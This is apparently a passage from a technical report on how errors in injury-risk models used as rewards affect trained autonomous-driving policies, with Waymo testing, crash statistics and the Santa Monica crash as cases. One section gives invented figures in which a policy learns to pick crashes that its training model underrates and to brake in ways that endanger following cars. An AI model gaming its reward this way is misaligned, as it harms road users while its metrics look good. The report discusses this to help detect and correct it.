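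Comparing the policy's plan with the fallback's does not protect against a wrong harm formula, because the same formula scores both plans. The formula adds up the squared relative speeds of the collisions. Suppose the policy's plan leads to one impact at 10 m/s and the fallback's plan to two at 7.5 m/s, all between cars of equal mass with one occupant each. The scores are 100 and 112.5, so the program follows the policy. But if the risk of death rises with the fourth power of speed, as in Joksch's rule, the policy's plan causes 58% more expected deaths than the fallback's.

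A designer can avoid this by scoring both plans with a second injury model, fitted to different crashes, and using the policy's plan only if it scores better under both models. In this example, the policy's plan scores worse under Joksch's rule, so it would be rejected. The check still misses errors that the two models share.

Alternatively, the fallback can ignore injury estimates altogether. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, the car brakes at a constant 7 m/s² when it detects an obstacle, and the injury curve is used only later, to calculate the system's overall risk. If the curve were wrong, engineers could misjudge how safe the car is, but the car would brake the same way. However, a fixed response is less flexible. In the one-second conflict, braking at 7 instead of 8 m/s² would raise the impact speed from 14 to about 22 km/h. A fixed response also depends on detecting the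 obstacle and may cause a rear-end collision.

### Matching protections to errors

Pan and colleagues' 2022 paper sorts reward errors into three types. Misweighting gives the right quantities the wrong weights. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to measure a concept, such as delta-v to measure a pedestrian's injury. A scope error measures the right quantity over too narrow a range, such as by counting only occupants' injuries. The most direct test of these protections would be to train a policy on a deliberately wrong injury curve and score it with a better one, but none of the experiments above did this.

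| Protection | Errors it addresses | Errors it leaves | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with an upper bound | Curve errors on which the models disagree | Shared errors; people missing from every model | Other tasks: racing simulator (2019) |
| CVaR | Rare, severe outcomes that an average hides | A wrong curve | Other tasks: junctions, with collision-based rewards |
| Limit on expected cost | Misweighting of safety against travel | Errors in the cost itself | With an injury model as the cost, but no test of a wrong one |
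| Ranked objectives | Misweighting between safety, progress and comfort | The choice between unavoidable crashes | Other tasks: junctions, with collision-based rewards |
| Speed caps and safe distances | All three types, in the conflicts they prevent | Wrong assumptions about sight, braking or other drivers | RSS as a penalty at junctions, without an injury model |
| Penalty for leaving a base policy | All three types, where they reward unusual driving | Errors in common situations; human faults | Other tasks: traffic flow, insulin dosing and others (2024) |
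| Inverse reward design | Scope errors involving features absent from the design scenes | Harms that no candidate reward includes | Other tasks: grid world (2017) |
| Fallback chosen by the same formula | A badly trained policy | All three types | With squared relative speed, not an injury curve |
| Fixed braking response | Errors in the injury model during the emergency | Missed detections; collisions from behind | Described in BMW's framework, not tested against a wrong curve |

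## Judging the trained policy in simulation and on the road

Training favours driving that the injury model rates as mild, so an assessor should grade the finished policy with measures that the training did not use. Useful measures are the number of collisions, the impact speed, the harm estimated by a second injury model fitted to different crashes, and injuries to people outside the original conflict, such as those in the car behind. The invented figures below compare a policy's results in 10,000 simulated conflicts before and after training.

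| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries, training model | 40 | 24 |
| Collisions | 500 | 510 |
| Average impact speed with pedestrians | 20 km/h | 23 km/h |
| Serious injuries, second model | 42 | 45 |
| Serious injuries in following vehicles | 6 | 11 |

Estimated injuries fell by 40% under the injury model used in training. The other rows suggest that the policy learned to choose crashes whose injury risk this model underestimates, and to brake in ways that endanger the car behind. No single measure is enough, because collision counts don't measure severity, impact speed doesn't show who is hit, and two injury models can have the same errors.

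*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes scenario tests in which the software must do at least as well as a simulated human driver on both the number of collisions and the number of "serious injury events". It must do so within each group of similar conflicts, and separately for vehicles and for vulnerable road users. The same injury model scores the software and the human, which works if the two crash in similar ways. But if the model underestimates injury risk in side contacts, it favours whichever driver has more of them.

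An event counts as serious if the modelled MAIS3+ risk reaches 5% in a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot or 10% for any other vulnerable road user. The lower threshold for children compensates for pedestrian risk curves that did not account for age. On the German serious-injury curve, which may not be the one Waymo used, a 10% risk corresponds to an impact at 28 km/h and a 1.5% risk to one at 1 km/h. With that curve, almost any contact with a child would count as serious, and hitting an adult at 30 km/h would count the same as hitting one at 60 km/h.

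The collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the vehicle. Kusano and colleagues say this does not affect the comparison, because the software and the human model would have the same outcome in them. That seems doubtful when one brakes harder than the other. The tests also leave out later collisions with road users who were not part of the original conflict, since estimating those would require predicting how other people behave. Injuries caused to others therefore need a separate test.

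### Replaying a conflict with an attentive driver

The simulated human driver in these tests comes from counterfactual simulation. Engineers reconstruct everyone's path and speed in a conflict, then replace one driver with a model from a chosen moment onwards. They calculate whether a collision still happens and how harmful it would be.

Waymo's model driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents someone who is never drunk, tired or looking away, so no real person drives like this all the time. Its response time depends on how abruptly the danger develops:

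response time = c + s × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of the surprising event to its end, and c and s come from data on human drivers. A lower c represents a quicker driver, so Waymo's use of a lower c in tests with vulnerable road users makes the standard stricter. The simulation then runs braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, an advantage a real driver would not have.

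It is hard to decide when to start timing a response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear moment at which a danger begins. One solution, which Waymo uses, is to start timing at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) applied the model to 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and reduced serious-injury risk by 93%, while the NIEON model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The sample is small, the difference in prevented crashes is only two, and all four authors worked for Waymo.

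Scanlon and colleagues also note that the comparison covers only collision avoidance, meaning the emergency response, because the model driver starts with the automated vehicle's own speed and position from before the conflict. It does not cover conflict avoidance, such as keeping a safe distance or slowing down where someone could be hidden.

### The Santa Monica crash

That limit became the subject of a public dispute after January 23, 2026, when an empty Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary facts in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, and was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite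 lane, on the side away from the Waymo vehicle, and crossed quickly between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo vehicle braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company says its model of a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph in the same situation. On the German serious-injury curve, these impact speeds give risks of 2.8% and 6.8%, although the curve excludes children and overstates the risk of slow impacts.

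If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from braking about a quarter of a second sooner. Assuming a human response a tenth of a second faster would lower the 14 mph figure to about 12 mph, and assuming one a tenth of a second slower would raise it to about 16 mph. Waymo's account does not include the response time it used. The Robot Report called the 14 mph figure difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, urged the company to share one, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

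The NTSB has not published a probable cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA also planned to examine how Waymo's vehicles observe speed limits near schools and what this one did after the impact. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB, citing video, describes a queue at a stop sign, but either could hide a child.

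The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so the vehicle left the 15 mph zone less than two seconds before impact. The NTSB has not said how fast it drove in the 15 mph zone.

Koopman's objection to the word "unavoidable" concerns this crash. Koopman argues that a child emerging between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off, so a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand or taken a different route. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, notes in Waymo's favour that its vehicles follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster impact would have been much more severe.

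### Where the replay starts

A short calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Over a given distance, constant braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. The Waymo vehicle's braking took off at least

17² − 6² = 253, which is 15.9²

With the same response, a vehicle approaching at 15.9 mph or less would have stopped before reaching the girl. The table adds a human driver, assuming that the human and the software both brake at 8 m/s² and that the software takes 0.5 seconds to respond. Under these assumptions, the human would have to take 0.76 seconds to respond to match Waymo's figure of 14 mph.

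| Approach speed | Impact speed, software | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 23 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | 9 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops | 5 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | Stops |

Waymo's replay starts when the girl appears, so both drivers approach at 17 mph and the software does much better. If the replay started at the corner, each driver would choose an approach speed. A human who chose 14 mph would have hit her at a slightly lower speed than the software did, and one who chose 13 mph would have stopped in time. A human driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit her before braking. The software reacted faster in every case, but whether it drove better than a human depends on how fast that human would have approached.

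The table assumes the girl stays in the car's path, but she came from the vehicle's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed. A car arriving slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

In larger tests, whether a collision can be avoided also depends on the look-ahead time. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts an object into a vehicle's path, classes a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² from the recorded speed cannot prevent it. At a look-ahead time of half a second, 22% of the samples in one of its datasets and 28% in the other were unavoidable, but none were at longer look-ahead times.

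An assessor should therefore ask for two replays of a serious conflict, one starting when the person becomes visible and one starting when a careful driver might have begun to slow down. The second replay needs a model of how careful drivers approach schools and parked cars, and NIEON does not provide one.

### Crash rates on the road

Crash rates avoid this problem because they reflect every decision the vehicle made before a conflict. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The researchers compared crashes in the reports that companies must file with NHTSA to police-reported human crashes in the same areas and on the same types of road. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%.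 None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The table gives the number of crashes with any reported injury for the main crash types.

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
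| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Differences in reporting complicate the comparison. Companies have to report any alleged injury, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this in the any-injury category but not for serious injuries, so human drivers probably look somewhat better than they are in the serious-injury comparison.

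Another choice that favours Waymo is to count a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it. If Waymo cannot get the report in time, it marks the case as unknown. The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, such as when a cyclist falls while avoiding it. Police data on human drivers have the same omission, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

Most of the researchers behind these studies work for Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, lists seven authors, all with Waymo email addresses. They include everyone who wrote the 56.7-million-mile study. Both studies went through peer review, and Waymo publishes the data that others need to repeat the calculations.

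The best outside check is the July 2026 preprint by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They started with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads, occurred under manual control or had incomplete descriptions, which left 736. All three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the vehicle had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

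Waymo vehicles without a human driver had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75% lower. The overall evidence is strong, but the evidence for some crash types is weak. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

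The IIHS study's funding and judgements were independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied both the mileage data and the crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers, which is a reasonable way to agree on methods but is another tie to the company.

Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for unreported crashes and for driving mostly in the busier parts of the city, whereas the IIHS figure covers an urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the first benchmark and 47% below the second. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that nobody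 would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate is lower than either benchmark, but the size of the advantage is less certain than the published intervals suggest.

### What three serious crashes can show

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. The published percentages imply 3 such crashes where about 58 would be expected. To find the range of underlying rates consistent with 3 crashes, statisticians usually treat the count as a Poisson variable, which describes rare, independent events. The upper limit is the expected number λ at which 3 or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

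e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, which gives λ = 8.77

The lower limit is 0.62, the value at which 3 or more serious crashes would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of between 85% and 99%. If three of the crashes with an unknown status were serious, the count would be 6 and the reduction would be between 77% and 96%. Even with such changes, serious crashes would still be much rarer than under human driving, unless the human benchmark is badly wrong.

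Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 6 in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with half that rate would be expected to have 3, but the confidence interval around 3 includes 6. The whole interval would fall below the human rate only after about 730 million miles, when the fleet would be expected to have 8 fatal crashes and human drivers 16.

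### Why a low crash rate does not validate the reward

A crash rate measures the combined effect of sensors, maps, route choice, speed limits, remote assistance, safety checks and what the policy learned from its reward. The injury model's influence is clearest when a crash is unavoidable but the vehicle can still affect how it happens. In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the vehicle was stationary beforehand, so it could hardly have chosen a milder impact in the last second. Waymo's figures also pool many software versions, which hides the effect of any single change to the reward.

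Suppose that correcting a flawed injury model would prevent 10% of the remaining serious-injury crashes. Even a 50% chance of detecting this from crash counts alone would require about 730 serious-injury crashes with each version of the software, or about 66 billion miles per version at Waymo's present rate of such crashes. No company can wait that long, and waiting would mean allowing hundreds of serious injuries.

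A serious crash does not show that the injury model is wrong, because other faults can contribute, as perception errors did in the Cruise dragging case. Engineers can get better evidence by examining individual crashes and near misses. For each one, they can compare the predicted injury with any diagnosed injury and check whether another credible injury model would have favoured a different manoeuvre.

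### Updating the injury model from the fleet

A fleet's logs contain much of what crash investigators have to reconstruct, including the speed, angle and point of contact. They also include contacts that hurt nobody, which are missing from databases such as GIDAS. The Santa Monica crash adds a case of a child hit at a known low speed, with minor injuries. The logs contain no medical diagnoses, and the federal reports give only the highest alleged severity in the whole crash, so a developer who wants a MAIS grade for each person needs hospital records.

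Suppose that the model predicts 12 serious injuries in a group of logged contacts and doctors diagnose 6. Halving the curve would rely too heavily on a small sample. A standard remedy is to give the old curve a weight w, expressed as a number of injuries, and multiply its risks by

(w + observed) / (w + predicted)

With w = 10, the multiplier is 16/22, or 0.73, so each risk falls by 27%. The weight should depend on how many injuries the old curve is based on and how closely its crashes resemble the fleet's. The analyst should do this separately for each type of road user and crash.

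Fleet data have their own biases, including wrong injury labels. *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*, an entry in the AI incident registry The Machine Record, describes a May 2024 crash that Waymo's report lists as serious, while the police described mild to moderate injuries. A label can also describe an injury from a different impact. The registry's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* covers a July 2026 crash in which a car hit a pedestrian and then a Waymo vehicle. Waymo's report includes the pedestrian's serious injury, so an automatic update could wrongly attribute it to the collision with the Waymo vehicle.

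In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside. An analyst could easily record these as crashes with uninjured occupants, which would make the injury-risk curve understate the risk to passengers. Changes in the reporting rules can make the curve overstate it. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, which removed many minor contacts from the public data and would push a refitted curve upwards.

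The policy also affects which crash data the fleet collects. If the model underestimates the injury risk of a kind of crash, the fleet will have more of those crashes, and the injuries will eventually expose the error. The policy will avoid crashes whose risk the model overestimates, so the fleet will collect almost no data that could correct the mistake, and developers have to look for these errors in crashes involving human drivers and in laboratory tests.

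Near misses are far more common than injuries, but they provide different information. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulated what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over, using models of how other road users would respond. Scanlon and colleagues report that 29 of the 47 contacts recorded in 2019 were simulated in this way. Such cases help estimate how often conflicts occur and at what speeds, but they can't correct the injury curve, because any injury in a simulated contact comes from an injury model. Waymo also compares conflicts from road testing with its library of test scenarios and adds any that are missing.

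### When to retrain and retest

We propose that, after any change to the injury model, engineers rescore the existing policy on stored conflicts, which requires no training. They should then retrain the policy if it often chooses a manoeuvre that, under the new model, does much more harm than an available alternative.

An unexpected number of injuries should also trigger a review. If the model predicts 2 serious injuries in a group and is right, the chance of seeing 6 or more is 1.7%. However, a developer who checks 12 such groups every quarter would still see about 0.8 false alarms of this kind each year. Engineers should therefore check the injury records first, and retrain if the excess is real.

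After retraining, the developer has to repeat the tests for every group of road users, since a change meant to protect cyclists may affect how the vehicle brakes in front of other cars. The developer should keep part of the fleet data out of the training model and reserve it for these tests. If the same new crashes update both the training model and the second model that grades the policy, the two models will begin to share errors.

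A recent recall shows why a fix needs checking on the road. Waymo vehicles had driven past stopped school buses, and the company said it had fully deployed corrective software by November 17, 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA has since opened a query into whether the fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after November 17. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in any of the crash rates above.
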